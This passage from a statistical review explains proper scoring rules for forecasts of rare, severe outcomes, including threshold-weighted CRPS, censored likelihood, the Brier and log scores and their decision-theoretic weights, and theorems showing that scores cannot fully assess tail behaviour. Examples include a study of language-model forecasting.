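For the severity part, they multiply the forecast density by the weight and rescale it,

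$$f_w(y)=\frac{w(y)f(y)}{P_w},\qquad P_w=\int w(z)f(z)\,dz,$$

then apply any proper score $S_0$ to the rescaled forecast $F_w$ and multiply the result by $w(y)$. That last step is outcome weighting, but it is harmless here. The scorer has already made the adjustment that plain outcome weighting tempts forecasters to make themselves, so they have no reason to distort their reports.

On its own, this part depends only on the shape of the forecast in the weighted range. If $S_0$ is the log score, it is the conditional likelihood score, apart from a term that the forecast does not affect. Holzmann and Klar therefore add a strictly proper score $s$ for the chance $P_w$:

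$$w(y)\,S_0(F_w,y)+w(y)\,s(P_w,1)+\big(1-w(y)\big)\,s(P_w,0).$$

With an all-or-nothing weight, the last two terms score the forecast probability that the outcome will pass the threshold. If $S_0$ and $s$ are both log scores, the sum is the censored likelihood score, again apart from a term that does not depend on the forecast.

Choosing a different $s$ changes the penalty for errors in the chance. Holzmann and Klar show that a score proposed by Pelenis, the penalised weighted likelihood, fits the same construction but penalises these errors less. If A is correct, C's exaggeration worsens its average score by 0.368 under the censored likelihood and by 0.239 under Pelenis's score. The choice is harder when the two parts have different units. A CRPS for severity might be in hours of outage, while a Brier score for the chance lies between 0 and 1, so someone has to decide how many hours should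 count the same as a given error in the chance.

De Punder and colleagues avoid the second score by censoring both the forecast and the outcome, then applying the original rule to the result, much as in the second form of the threshold-weighted CRPS. Unlike rescaling, censoring keeps the chance of passing the threshold. They prove that, under mild conditions on where the censored probability goes, the method turns any strictly proper rule into one that ties two forecasts only if they agree throughout the range of interest.

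For a single threshold, the method applied to the CRPS gives the threshold-weighted CRPS. For a range with two ends, the two scores can differ. Suppose the range of interest is outages of two to eight hours, and two forecasts agree within it, but one puts its remaining probability below two hours and the other puts it above eight. The censored score does not distinguish between them, but the threshold-weighted CRPS does, because $F(x)$ at any threshold inside the range includes all the probability below two hours. De Punder and colleagues accept that this extra information can be useful. It is a drawback only for someone who wants the score to disregard everything outside the range.

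### Weighting quantiles

Gneiting and Ranjan also proposed weighting the forecast's quantiles. The $\alpha$ quantile $q_\alpha$ is the value that the outcome stays below with forecast probability $\alpha$, and the CRPS is an integral over quantiles as well as over thresholds. The quantile-weighted version is

$$\int_0^1 v(\alpha)\;2\big(\mathbf{1}\{y<q_\alpha\}-\alpha\big)\big(q_\alpha-y\big)\,d\alpha,$$

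where $v(\alpha)\ge0$ is now a weight on probability levels, and $v(\alpha)=1$ throughout gives the ordinary CRPS. The true quantile has the best expected score at each level, so the weighted version is proper too.

An analyst might set the quantile weight $v$ to 1 for the top tenth of each forecast and to 0 for the rest. On a calm day, when a forecast puts 90% of its probability below 5 metres per second, the score then evaluates only the part of the forecast above 5. On a stormy day it may evaluate only the part above 25. The range can even differ between two forecasters on the same day. For this reason *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes quantile weighting as generally less useful than threshold weighting. Someone who wants good forecasts of dangerous winds has a particular wind speed in mind, and a weight on quantiles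 cannot specify it.

### Several variables at once

Severe harm does not always involve an extreme value. Three moderately wet days in a row can cause a flood that none of them would have caused alone. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) extends threshold weighting to such cases by way of the third form of the threshold-weighted CRPS. That form needs only a distance between values and a transformation $v$, and both exist for lists of values as well as for single numbers. With Euclidean distance, the ordinary score for several variables is the energy score, and its threshold-weighted version is

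$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v(\mathbf X)-v(\mathbf y)\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|v(\mathbf X)-v(\mathbf X')\|.$$

The score stays proper because the forecast and the outcome go through the same transformation. Choosing $v$ is difficult. For a single variable, the weight determines $v$ up to a constant, but Allen notes that there is no such standard link for several variables. Replacing each day's rain with $\max(x_i,t_i)$ would treat three days just below their thresholds like three dry days, even if their combined rain caused a flood. To capture the flood, an analyst could map every three-day sequence with a harmless total to one fixed point and leave the other sequences unchanged.

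The same transformation works for the variogram score, which compares the forecast and observed differences between pairs of variables and so tests whether the forecast gets the dependence between them right.

Allen's software also offers multivariate scores that, like the conditional likelihood score, rescale the forecast to the range of interest. These scores are undefined if the forecast gives that range no probability, which happens easily when the forecast is a sample. A forecast made of 18 simulation runs, for example, may well have no run beyond a high threshold. Allen recommends these scores only for events that are not rare, or with a weight that is positive everywhere.

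### Extremes of different sizes

An average of the threshold-weighted CRPS over many places or systems depends mostly on those with the largest extremes. The score is in the units of the outcome, so where extremes are ten times larger, the same relative error adds ten times as much to the score. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues object to this for rainfall because buildings and drains are adapted to local conditions, so accuracy is equally important everywhere.

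Their scaled version divides the error by the forecast's own spread. With lower scores better, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|v(X)-v(y)|}{\mathbb{E}\,|v(X)-v(X')|}+\tfrac12\log\mathbb{E}\,|v(X)-v(X')|.$$

The logarithm prevents a forecaster from improving the score just by widening the spread. Multiplying every value and the threshold by ten leaves the ratio unchanged and adds $\tfrac12\log10$ to the second term for every forecast, so the difference between two forecasts' scores stays the same.

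Ólafsdóttir and colleagues tested this on the Great Lakes, using annual maximum water levels from 1918 to 2020. The fitted distribution had a scale parameter of 0.395 for Lake Michigan–Huron, more than twice the 0.175 for Lake Superior. They simulated 1,000 series of 100 years for each lake and scored two flawed models. The first had the correct scale for Michigan–Huron but made Superior's 1.5 times too large, and the second did the reverse. Since the relative errors are equal, a score that treats the lakes alike should rank each model first about half the time. The threshold-weighted CRPS ranked the first model higher far more often, while the scaled version came closer to an even split.

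The property they prove is narrower than full independence of scale. It covers small errors in the shape of the forecast above a high enough threshold, but not the probability of exceeding that threshold, which usually depends on scale as well. The censored likelihood score has the same property without rescaling, but it requires a density, which many simulation models do not provide. The scaled score is undefined when a forecast gives no probability to values above the threshold, because the forecast's spread after censoring is then zero. The unscaled score still works in this case.

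Scaling is also not always desirable. An operator who pays for each hour of outage loses more from a large error on a large system, and the unscaled score penalises that error more heavily.

### What each rule ignores

Every rule here gives the true distribution the best expected score, so in practice the rules differ in which errors they don't penalise. For rules with a threshold, the table uses a weight of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, unless noted.

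| Rule | What it ignores | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | How the forecast divides probability below the threshold | Large extremes dominate an average over places |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS with weight $1+\gamma$ above the threshold | Nothing, though errors below the threshold count for less | The modeller must choose $\gamma$ by trial |
| Conditional likelihood | The division of probability below the threshold, and the chance of passing it | Undefined if the forecast rules out passing the threshold |
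| Censored likelihood | The division of probability below the threshold, and how close the forecast came to a severe outcome | Needs a density; infinite if a severe outcome had a forecast density of zero |
| Holzmann and Klar's sum | The division of probability below the threshold | Someone must set the balance between chance and severity |
| Quantile-weighted CRPS, upper quantiles only | The forecast's lower quantiles | The range it examines moves with the forecast |
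| Scaled weighted CRPS | The division of probability below the threshold, and the absolute size of extremes | Undefined if the forecast gives no probability above the threshold |

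## Scores for yes-or-no failures, and what they hide

Threshold weighting needs a scale of severity, but many records show only whether a system failed. The CRPS then reduces to a single Brier score, and weighting only multiplies that score by a constant, which doesn't change how forecasts rank. An analyst can still choose which probabilities matter most. Distinguishing a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance may be more important than distinguishing 40% from 50%, and proper scores differ a great deal in how heavily they penalise mistaking one for the other.

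### One operator for every cut-off

Suppose an operator takes precautions before each use if the forecast probability of failure exceeds a cut-off $c$. An unnecessary precaution carries a loss of $c$, a missed failure carries a loss of $1-c$, and a correct decision carries none. If the true chance of failure is $q$, the average loss is $(1-q)c$ with precautions and $q(1-c)$ without them, so taking precautions gives the lower average loss exactly when $q>c$. If a missed failure is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, $c$ is about 2%, the cut-off given earlier.

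Now imagine many operators who use the same forecast $p$ but have different cut-offs. Add up their losses, and let $w(c)\ge0$ be the weight on those with cut-off $c$. If the system fails, the operators who lose are those with cut-offs above $p$, because they did nothing. If it works, the losers are those with cut-offs below $p$. The total is a score for the forecast:

$$S(p,1)=\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc,\qquad S(p,0)=\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

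Any score of this form is proper. A forecast of $q$ leads every operator to the decision with the lowest expected loss, so no other forecast can lower the expected total. If $w$ is positive everywhere, the score is strictly proper.

The converse is less obvious. Under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form, apart from terms that do not depend on the forecast. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version for smooth scores in 1966, and Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave the most general one. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, prove the smooth case in a few lines. If the score is proper, the expected score $q\,S(p,1)+(1-q)\,S(p,0)$ has its minimum at $p=q$, so its slope there is zero. Writing $S'$ for the derivative with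 respect to the forecast, this means

$$-\frac{S'(q,1)}{1-q}=\frac{S'(q,0)}{q}.$$

Call this common value $w(q)$. Then $S'(p,1)=-(1-p)\,w(p)$ and $S'(p,0)=p\,w(p)$, and integrating gives the two formulas above.

Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing $w$. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper score to another in general, but someone who knows roughly when a forecast's users would act has a reason to prefer some weights to others.

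Accuracy measures forecasts at a single cut-off of 50%, which suits only operators who consider a false alarm as bad as a missed failure. Accuracy is still very common. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no prediction reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper score such as the Brier or log score.

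### The weights behind the Brier and log scores

A constant weight of 2 gives

$$S(p,1)=\int_p^1 2(1-c)\,dc=(1-p)^2,\qquad S(p,0)=\int_0^p 2c\,dc=p^2,$$

which is the Brier score. (Some authors give its weight as 1, which halves the score and changes no ranking.) With $w(c)=1/(c(1-c))$ the integrals become

$$S(p,1)=\int_p^1\frac{dc}{c}=-\log p,\qquad S(p,0)=\int_0^p\frac{dc}{1-c}=-\log(1-p),$$

which is the log score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining forecasts, checked this second identity in a simulation. It measured how far a simple average of forecasts fell short of an ideal forecaster, once from the log score and once from the operators' losses. Both calculations gave 0.0891 bits per round.

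The Brier score spreads its weight evenly over probability cut-offs. Flores and colleagues point out that the log score spreads it evenly over log-odds, so each tenfold change in the odds gets the same weight. Under the log score, cut-offs between 0.1% and 1% have about as much weight as those between 50% and 91%. Under the Brier score, the first range has 0.9% of the total weight and the second has 41%.

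### A true chance of one in a thousand

The operators also show what a wrong forecast costs. If $p$ is above the true chance $q$, the only operators who decide wrongly are those with cut-offs between the two, who take precautions that are not worthwhile. Each of them loses $(1-q)c-q(1-c)=c-q$ on average. If $p$ is too low, the operators between $p$ and $q$ fail to take precautions that would have been worthwhile, and each loses $q-c$. The expected score is therefore worse than that of the true probability by

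$$\int_q^p (c-q)\,w(c)\,dc\ \text{ if } p>q,\qquad \int_p^q (q-c)\,w(c)\,dc\ \text{ if } p<q.$$

For the Brier score this excess is $(p-q)^2$. For the log score it is

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

If the true chance is 0.1%, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% are both wrong by a factor of ten. Their expected excess Brier scores are $0.009^2=8.1\times10^{-5}$ and $0.0009^2=8.1\times10^{-7}$. The overestimate's penalty is 100 times as large because operators who act on it decide wrongly over a range of cut-offs ten times as wide, and their average loss over that range is also ten times as large. Under the log score, the expected excess is 0.0067 for the overestimate and 0.0014 for the underestimate, a ratio of about 4.8. The ratio is smaller because the log score gives extra weight to very low cut-offs.

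The relative gap between the log and Brier scores widens as failures become rarer. When the true chance of failure, $q$, is small, the penalty for a tenfold overestimate is about $6.7q$ under the log score and $81q^2$ under the Brier score. If $q$ falls from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, the log penalty shrinks tenfold and the Brier penalty shrinks a hundredfold.

The log score also gives more credit for useful information about rare failures. In the earlier example, the forecaster who used the warning sign correctly beat a constant forecast of 0.1% by 2.4% on the Brier score and by 21% on the log score.

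### Moving the weight to low cut-offs

An analyst is not limited to these two scores. Buja and colleagues propose a family of weights shaped like the beta distribution,

$$w(c)=c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives the Brier score, apart from the factor of 2, and $\alpha=\beta=0$ gives the log score. With $\alpha=\beta=-\tfrac12$, the weight rises even faster towards 0 and 1 than under the log score. This weight corresponds to the usual loss in boosting, a method that adds up many small models. In terms of probabilities, that loss is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ after a failure and $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ otherwise. As $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow together, the weight concentrates around 50% and the score approaches accuracy.

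Unequal values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ shift the emphasis. If both are positive, the weight is centred on $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and becomes more concentrated as their sum increases. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) similarly recommends an asymmetric weight for clinical risk models, to reflect what is known about the relevant cut-offs.

For operators who act at around 2%, an analyst might choose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=49$. More than 99% of the weight then lies below a cut-off of 10%. Scaled so that the weights add up to 1, the score is

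$$S(p,1)=0.98\,(1-p)^{50},\qquad S(p,0)=0.02-(1-p)^{49}+0.98\,(1-p)^{50}.$$

A forecast of zero receives a penalty of 0.98 if a failure occurs, while a forecast of certain failure receives a penalty of 0.02 if none occurs. The first penalty is 49 times the second, but the score is still proper. If the true chance of failure is 1%, the best forecast is 1%, whereas outcome weighting would inflate it.

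The table gives the expected excess for three errors. Each score has its own units, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Score | 1% when the truth is 0.1% | 0.01% when the truth is 0.1% | Ratio of the first two | 40% when the truth is 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brier | 0.000081 | 0.00000081 | 100 | 0.010 |
| Log | 0.0067 | 0.0014 | 4.8 | 0.022 |
| Boosting | 0.0471 | 0.0468 | 1.0 | 0.022 |
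| Beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=49$ | 0.0014 | 0.000019 | 73 | 0.0000000004 |

On average, the Brier score penalises forecasting 40% when the true chance is 30% over 100 times as heavily as forecasting 1% when the true chance is 0.1%. The beta weight reverses this and barely penalises the 40% forecast. But it does little to discourage underestimates of very small chances. Someone who acts at 2% would do nothing at either 0.01% or 0.1%, so confusing the two rarely matters to them. Penalising such underestimates as heavily as overestimates requires a weight that, like the boosting weight, rises steeply as the chance approaches zero. Such a weight makes sense only if some users would act on chances that small.

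### Fitting a model that is too simple

The weight affects a fitted model most when the model is too simple to match the true probabilities. Buja and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example from Hand and Vinciotti. Each case is a point in a square, and its chance of being a "yes" depends only on its direction from the bottom-left corner. The chance rises from 0 along the bottom edge to 1 along the left edge. All the points with a 30% chance lie on a straight line from that corner at 27 degrees to the bottom edge, and those with a 50% chance on a line at 45 degrees.

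Logistic regression can reproduce either line but not both, because its lines of equal probability are always parallel. Buja and colleagues simulated 4,000 points and fitted the model twice. With the log score, the model's 30% line ran roughly parallel to the true 50% line. With a beta weight centred on 30%, the model's 30% line came close to the true 30% line. The second fit is better only near the 30% cut-off, because its 50% line has the wrong slope.

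Their second example uses 724 cases from a dataset on diabetes among Pima people. They split the data at random 400 times, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. On half of the splits they fitted ordinary logistic regression, and on the other half they fitted the same model with a beta weight centred on 90%. They measured the losses of operators with four cut-offs. The weighted model did clearly better at a cut-off of 95%, and the improvement at 90% was borderline. At 50% it did slightly worse. The weight here emphasises high probabilities, but the result applies equally to low ones, because a 95% chance of diabetes is the same as a 5% chance of no diabetes.

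The gain in the diabetes data was modest. A breast-cancer example from Flores and colleagues shows a larger contrast. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a cut-off, but guidelines put that cut-off anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues therefore use a score that gives constant weight to cut-offs in a chosen range $[a,b]$ and none to the rest. To compute it, they move any forecast outside the range to the nearer end, and do the same to the outcome. Apart from scale, the score is

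$$\big(y-\text{clip}(p)\big)^2-\big(y-\text{clip}(y)\big)^2,$$

where $\text{clip}$ stands for that replacement. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because it cannot distinguish a forecast of 5% from one of 50% if $b$ is 3%.

They compared four models, one of which they had tuned to a 2% cut-off. Its ordinary Brier score was 0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others, and its log score was also the worst. But over the range from 1.66% to 3%, it scored 0.000545, against 0.000662 for the others, an 18% improvement. A clinic should prefer the tuned model if it uses the forecast only for this decision, but not if it also quotes the forecast to patients as their risk, since the poor overall scores mean that many of those numbers are misleading.

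### The price of a single surprise

The log score's sensitivity to small chances comes with an unlimited penalty for failures. The penalty for a failure after a forecast of $p$ is the total loss of all the operators with cut-offs above $p$, and the log weight grows so quickly near zero that this total has no upper limit. The penalty is at most 1 under the Brier score and 0.98 under the beta score above. Buja and colleagues show that the penalty for failures is unlimited whenever a score's weight adds up to infinity near zero, so it is also unlimited under the boosting score.

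One badly wrong forecast can therefore outweigh a long good record. The forecaster who knows the warning sign gains about 0.0016 per use on the log score over someone who always forecasts 0.1%. If this forecaster once puts the chance of failure at one in a trillion and the system fails, the penalty is 27.6, compared with 6.9 for the constant forecast. The difference cancels the gains from about 12,700 uses. On the Brier score, the penalty for the same failure is only 0.002 more than under the constant forecast, which cancels the Brier gains from about 80 uses.

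One argument for such a severe penalty is that a single failure is strong evidence against the claim that failure is practically impossible. The failure was a billion times more likely under the constant forecast than under the one-in-a-trillion forecast, and the difference of 20.7 between their log scores is the natural logarithm of that factor. A score that barely penalises the mistake gives forecasters little reason to avoid such extreme claims.

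The argument depends on reliable records, though. A clerk may record a failure that never happened, or software may round a forecast of 0.0004% down to zero. That one entry can then determine how the forecasters rank under the log score. Such errors affect the Brier score much less, but it also gives little credit for distinguishing a chance of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

A common compromise is to raise every forecast below a floor to that floor. With a floor of one in a million, the log score's penalty for a single failure is at most 13.8. This amounts to giving no weight to cut-offs below the floor, as in the log version of the score by Flores and colleagues. The score then can't distinguish a forecast of one in ten million from one in a million. The floor should therefore be no higher than the smallest chance on which anyone would act, which depends on the forecast's users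 rather than the data.

### When one threshold hides the upper tail

Many yes-or-no questions ask whether a quantity will pass a threshold. For example, "Will there be more than 1,000 cases?" turns a forecast of the number of cases into a forecast of one event. This threshold is different from the cut-off $c$, because it defines the event, whereas $c$ is a probability at which someone acts. The score uses only the forecast chance of passing 1,000 cases, so it can't show what the forecast implies about 2,000 or 20,000 cases, whatever $w(c)$ is chosen.

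Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) show in *Is Capability a Liability?* that this can reverse a comparison of language models. They built a forecasting test from an open-source strategy game in which computer players run rival civilisations. Each model read a report on a game in progress and forecast later events. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. Matched continuous questions asked how much money they would have, and the models answered with five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Merrill and colleagues scored the yes-or-no answers with the Brier score and the quantiles with the CRPS.

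They ranked the models (GPT-3.5 Turbo through Claude Opus 4.6) by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on standard tests. They then computed the rank correlation between capability and forecasting performance, which is 1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

| Forecasts from the game | Score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
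| Yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Continuous questions, shortest horizon | CRPS | +0.67 |
| Continuous questions, longest horizon | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Four quantities that often fall, all horizons | CRPS | −0.51 |
| The same forecasts, reduced to one threshold | Brier | +0.50 |

The last two rows rule out question wording as the explanation. Merrill and colleagues took the models' continuous forecasts of money, territory, population and number of cities, and calculated from them the probability that each quantity would exceed its median outcome across 55 games. The more capable models had better Brier scores on those probabilities, while the less capable ones had better CRPS on the same continuous forecasts.

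A forecast can have a better Brier score than another at one threshold but a much worse CRPS. Suppose forecast A gives a 60% chance of 800 cases and a 40% chance of 2,000, while forecast B gives a 70% chance of 800 and a 30% chance of 20,000. If 800 cases occur, B has the better Brier score for "more than 1,000 cases", at 0.09 against 0.16. But its CRPS is $0.3^2\times19{,}200=1{,}728$, nine times A's $0.4^2\times1{,}200=192$. B's Brier score is better because it put less probability above 1,000, and the score does not depend on how far above 1,000 that probability lies. The CRPS does, because it penalises B at every threshold from 800 to 20,000.

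The more capable models forecast higher 90th percentiles when a quantity was growing fast, but their lower percentiles did not rise in the same way. If the growth then stopped, the 90th percentile was far too high. Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health intervention, and found a correlation of −0.62. The correlation was +0.61 on series that grew in a straight line before a similar crash.

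Real data gave similar results when fast growth ended abruptly. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases and −0.67 for American house prices before the 2008 crisis. Merrill and colleagues chose those series knowing that the growth would end, so those series are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. Their measles data are better evidence because the 1,339 series cover every usable season in every state from 1928 to 1962. Forecasts two weeks ahead improved with capability (+0.64), but forecasts 16 weeks ahead got worse (−0.42). Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no such reversal.

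Naming the subject did not reliably help. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of the COVID-19 series, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39, but naming the hyperinflation episodes made no difference. One Claude Opus 4.6 response about Brazil in the 1980s included the possibility that a currency reform might end the inflation, but the forecast still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

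The more capable models had better-calibrated 90th percentiles, despite scoring worse on the CRPS. A calibrated 90th percentile lies above the outcome 90% of the time. The models' 90th percentiles did so 61% of the time on average at the longest horizon in the game, and only 21% of the time for measles at 16 weeks. They were usually too low, but those of the more capable models came closer to the 90% rate. The more capable models scored worse on the CRPS because some of their forecasts were far too high. On the measles data, several models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while three older Mistral models averaged around 400.

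Which score matters depends on how the forecast will be used. A hospital that only needs to know whether cases will exceed its capacity can rely on the forecast probability of passing that one threshold, and the more capable models did better on that measure. An agency that buys vaccine in proportion to a high percentile of the forecast would pay for the full size of each overshoot, so the CRPS better reflects its losses.

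The evidence also has statistical limits. The correlation of −0.42 in the game comes from 28 models, many of them from the same few companies, and its 95% interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02. It stayed negative when Merrill and colleagues left out each company's models in turn, and it strengthened to −0.68 when they kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families. More important for rare outcomes, the models' forecasts included no quantile above the 90th percentile, so the study covers only the beginning of the upper tail.

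Merrill and colleagues recommend that tests of language models include either a score such as the CRPS or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Their own measles results support the first option. For forecasts 16 weeks ahead, they computed the Brier score at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of observed outcomes. The more capable models did better at all nine, including the highest (+0.43), but worse on the CRPS for the same forecasts. Most of the CRPS penalty must therefore have come from thresholds beyond the 90th percentile, where a few forecasts reached far above anything that had occurred. Brier scores at thresholds chosen from past outcomes can miss such errors entirely.

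## What a tail score can and cannot detect

Under a proper tail score, the true distribution has the best expected score, but analysts see only the mean score over a limited number of cases, few of them severe. Even a very large sample may not reveal some errors far out in the tail, because they barely change the expected score.

### Ten outcomes in ten thousand cases

If one case in a thousand passes the threshold, a test set of 10,000 cases contains about ten that do. The other 9,990 count in only a limited way. When an outcome stays below the threshold $t$, its threshold-weighted CRPS is

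$$\int_t^\infty \big(1-F(x)\big)^2\,dx,$$

whatever the outcome was. These cases penalise a forecast for giving probability to severe outcomes, so they help to show how often such outcomes occur. Only the ten severe cases show how bad the outcomes get.

Ten failures in 10,000 cases give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Suppose one forecaster always gives the correct chance of 0.1% and another always gives 0.2%. The second gets the better log score whenever 15 or more failures occur, which happens in about 8% of test sets of this size. With 100,000 cases, the second would need at least 145 failures to score better, when the expected number is 100, and that almost never happens. Severity is just as uncertain. If the hours beyond the threshold follow an exponential distribution, their average over ten failures has a standard error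 of 32% of the true mean, and heavier tails make it larger.

Small samples also limit training. In their wind study, Wessel and colleagues fitted models to random subsets of the 124 stations, drawing 50 subsets of each size. Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS consistently improved that score on new data only when the subset was large enough. A threshold at the 90th percentile needed more stations than one at the 80th, and models for single stations gained little.

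### The rule of three

A test may also contain no severe failures at all. If each of $n$ independent trials has a chance $p$ of failure, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test of n independent trials produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. Lowering it to one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure, or a model that extrapolates beyond the test set.

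The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the uses that matter. If a tester runs each of 100 situations 100 times, and every run of a given situation produces the same result, $n$ is effectively 100 and the bound is 3%.

A scoring rule also cannot penalise an overconfident forecaster when no failures have occurred. If the true failure rate is one in ten thousand, 10,000 trials have a 37% chance of producing no failures. In that case, a forecaster who always said "impossible" gets a perfect Brier or log score.

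### A wrong tail with an almost perfect score

More data would solve these problems, but tail scores also face a theoretical objection. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that two forecasts can have similar expected scores without having similar tails. The results behind that warning use tail equivalence. Two distributions are tail equivalent if they have the same upper limit, which may be infinite, and the ratio of their chances of exceeding $x$ approaches a positive, finite number as $x$ approaches that limit. An exponential distribution and a power law are not tail equivalent, because the ratio of the power law's chance to the exponential's grows without bound.

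Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, proved that for any true distribution, weight function and gap $\varepsilon>0$, there is a forecast that is not tail equivalent to the truth but whose expected weighted CRPS is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They build this forecast by keeping the true distribution up to some high value $u$ and changing the tail beyond it.

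Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended this to every proper score whose expected values are finite. Let $\bar S(F,G)$ be the expected score of forecast $F$ when outcomes follow $G$. Take a distribution $H$ with a heavier tail than $G$ and mix a small share of it into the forecast, $F_\lambda=\lambda H+(1-\lambda)G$. If outcomes followed $F_\lambda$, a share $\lambda$ of them would come from $H$ and the rest from $G$, so

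$$\bar S(F_\lambda,F_\lambda)=\lambda\,\bar S(F_\lambda,H)+(1-\lambda)\,\bar S(F_\lambda,G),$$

and $\bar S(G,F_\lambda)$ splits in the same way.

Propriety means that $\bar S(F_\lambda,F_\lambda)\le\bar S(G,F_\lambda)$ and $\bar S(F_\lambda,H)\ge\bar S(H,H)$. Substituting both and rearranging gives

$$0\le\bar S(F_\lambda,G)-\bar S(G,G)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big(\bar S(G,H)-\bar S(H,H)\big).$$

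The bracket on the right is a fixed number, so the gap goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. But $H$ eventually dominates the tail of $F_\lambda$, however small $\lambda$ is.

For example, suppose outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. Let $H$ be a distribution with the same mean, in which an outage exceeds $x$ hours with probability $(1+x)^{-2}$, and let $\lambda$ be 0.001. The last column of the table shows how much worse the mixed forecast's expected score is than the best possible one.

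| Threshold | True chance of passing it | Forecast chance | Excess expected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (ordinary CRPS) | – | – | 0.000005% |
| 10 hours | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $5.4\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0006% |
| 20 hours | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $2.3\times10^{-6}$ | 1.7% |
| 30 hours | $9.4\times10^{-14}$ | $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | 12,000% |

The forecast overstates the chance of a 20-hour outage about 1,100 times, yet its ordinary CRPS is almost perfect.

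By the theorem, a forecast can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible and still have the wrong kind of tail. Under a strictly proper score, the true distribution still has a better expected score than any such forecast, though the difference may be very small. The theorem does not imply that every forecast with the wrong kind of tail scores close to the best.

Asking forecasters directly for a property of the tail does not help either. Suppose the largest possible loss is 10 under one distribution and 100 under another. Any mixture of the two has a largest possible loss of 100, even if the second makes up only a millionth of it. But the difference between the expected scores of the answers "10" and "100" changes steadily with the second distribution's share, so at some share the two answers tie, although only "100" is right. Brehmer and Strokorb conclude that no scoring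 function can guarantee that the true maximum is the only best answer, and that the same is true of the usual indices of how heavy a tail is. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, add that using several proper scores together does not remove the problem.

### Moving the threshold

Wessel and colleagues doubt that these results matter much in practice. Taillardat and colleagues put no limit on $u$, the value at which the false tail begins, so it may be larger than any value that will ever occur. Their result also assumes a fixed weight function, but an analyst can raise the threshold above $u$ and score the false tail directly. Raising the threshold also works in the outage example, even though a mixture has no single point where the false tail begins. With a threshold of 30 hours, the expected score of the mixed forecast is over 100 times the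 best possible one.

But a score with a high threshold can detect that a forecast gives the tail too little probability only if some outcomes exceed the threshold. Suppose the roles are reversed, so that the mixture is the truth and the exponential distribution is the forecast. Outages of more than 20 hours then occur about once in 440,000 cases. With a 20-hour threshold, the exponential forecast scores better than the mixture in every case until such an outage occurs, because it gives these outages less probability. A test of 10,000 cases would therefore favour the wrong forecast about 98% of the time.

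Taillardat and colleagues show that two imperfect forecasts can swap ranks as the threshold rises, so a forecaster who chooses the threshold afterwards can choose one that favours their forecast. *Beyond the record* (2026), which scores AI weather forecasts at thresholds set by past records, points out that raising the threshold can only remove penalties, so raw scores fall even if the forecasts are no better. Measuring skill relative to a reference model avoids this, but skill can also rise because the reference has become worse.

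Wessel and colleagues also tested whether the scores can identify a tail in practice. They simulated 1,000 outcomes, drawing 40% from a normal distribution centred on 2 and 60% from a generalised Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter controls how slowly the tail falls off. When they fixed the centre at its true value, both the ordinary and the threshold-weighted CRPS recovered the shape. When they estimated the centre and shape together, the ordinary CRPS gave a good estimate of the centre but not of the shape, and the threshold-weighted CRPS did the reverse.

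This supports using a tail score to fit a model whose form is roughly right. In such a model, one parameter governs both moderately and extremely severe outcomes, so the more common moderate outcomes carry information about the extreme ones. The mixed outage forecast has no such link, and the experiment doesn't cover cases like it. Brehmer and Strokorb accept that many users need only a high quantile or the average loss beyond one, which scores can assess more easily than the limiting behaviour of the tail.

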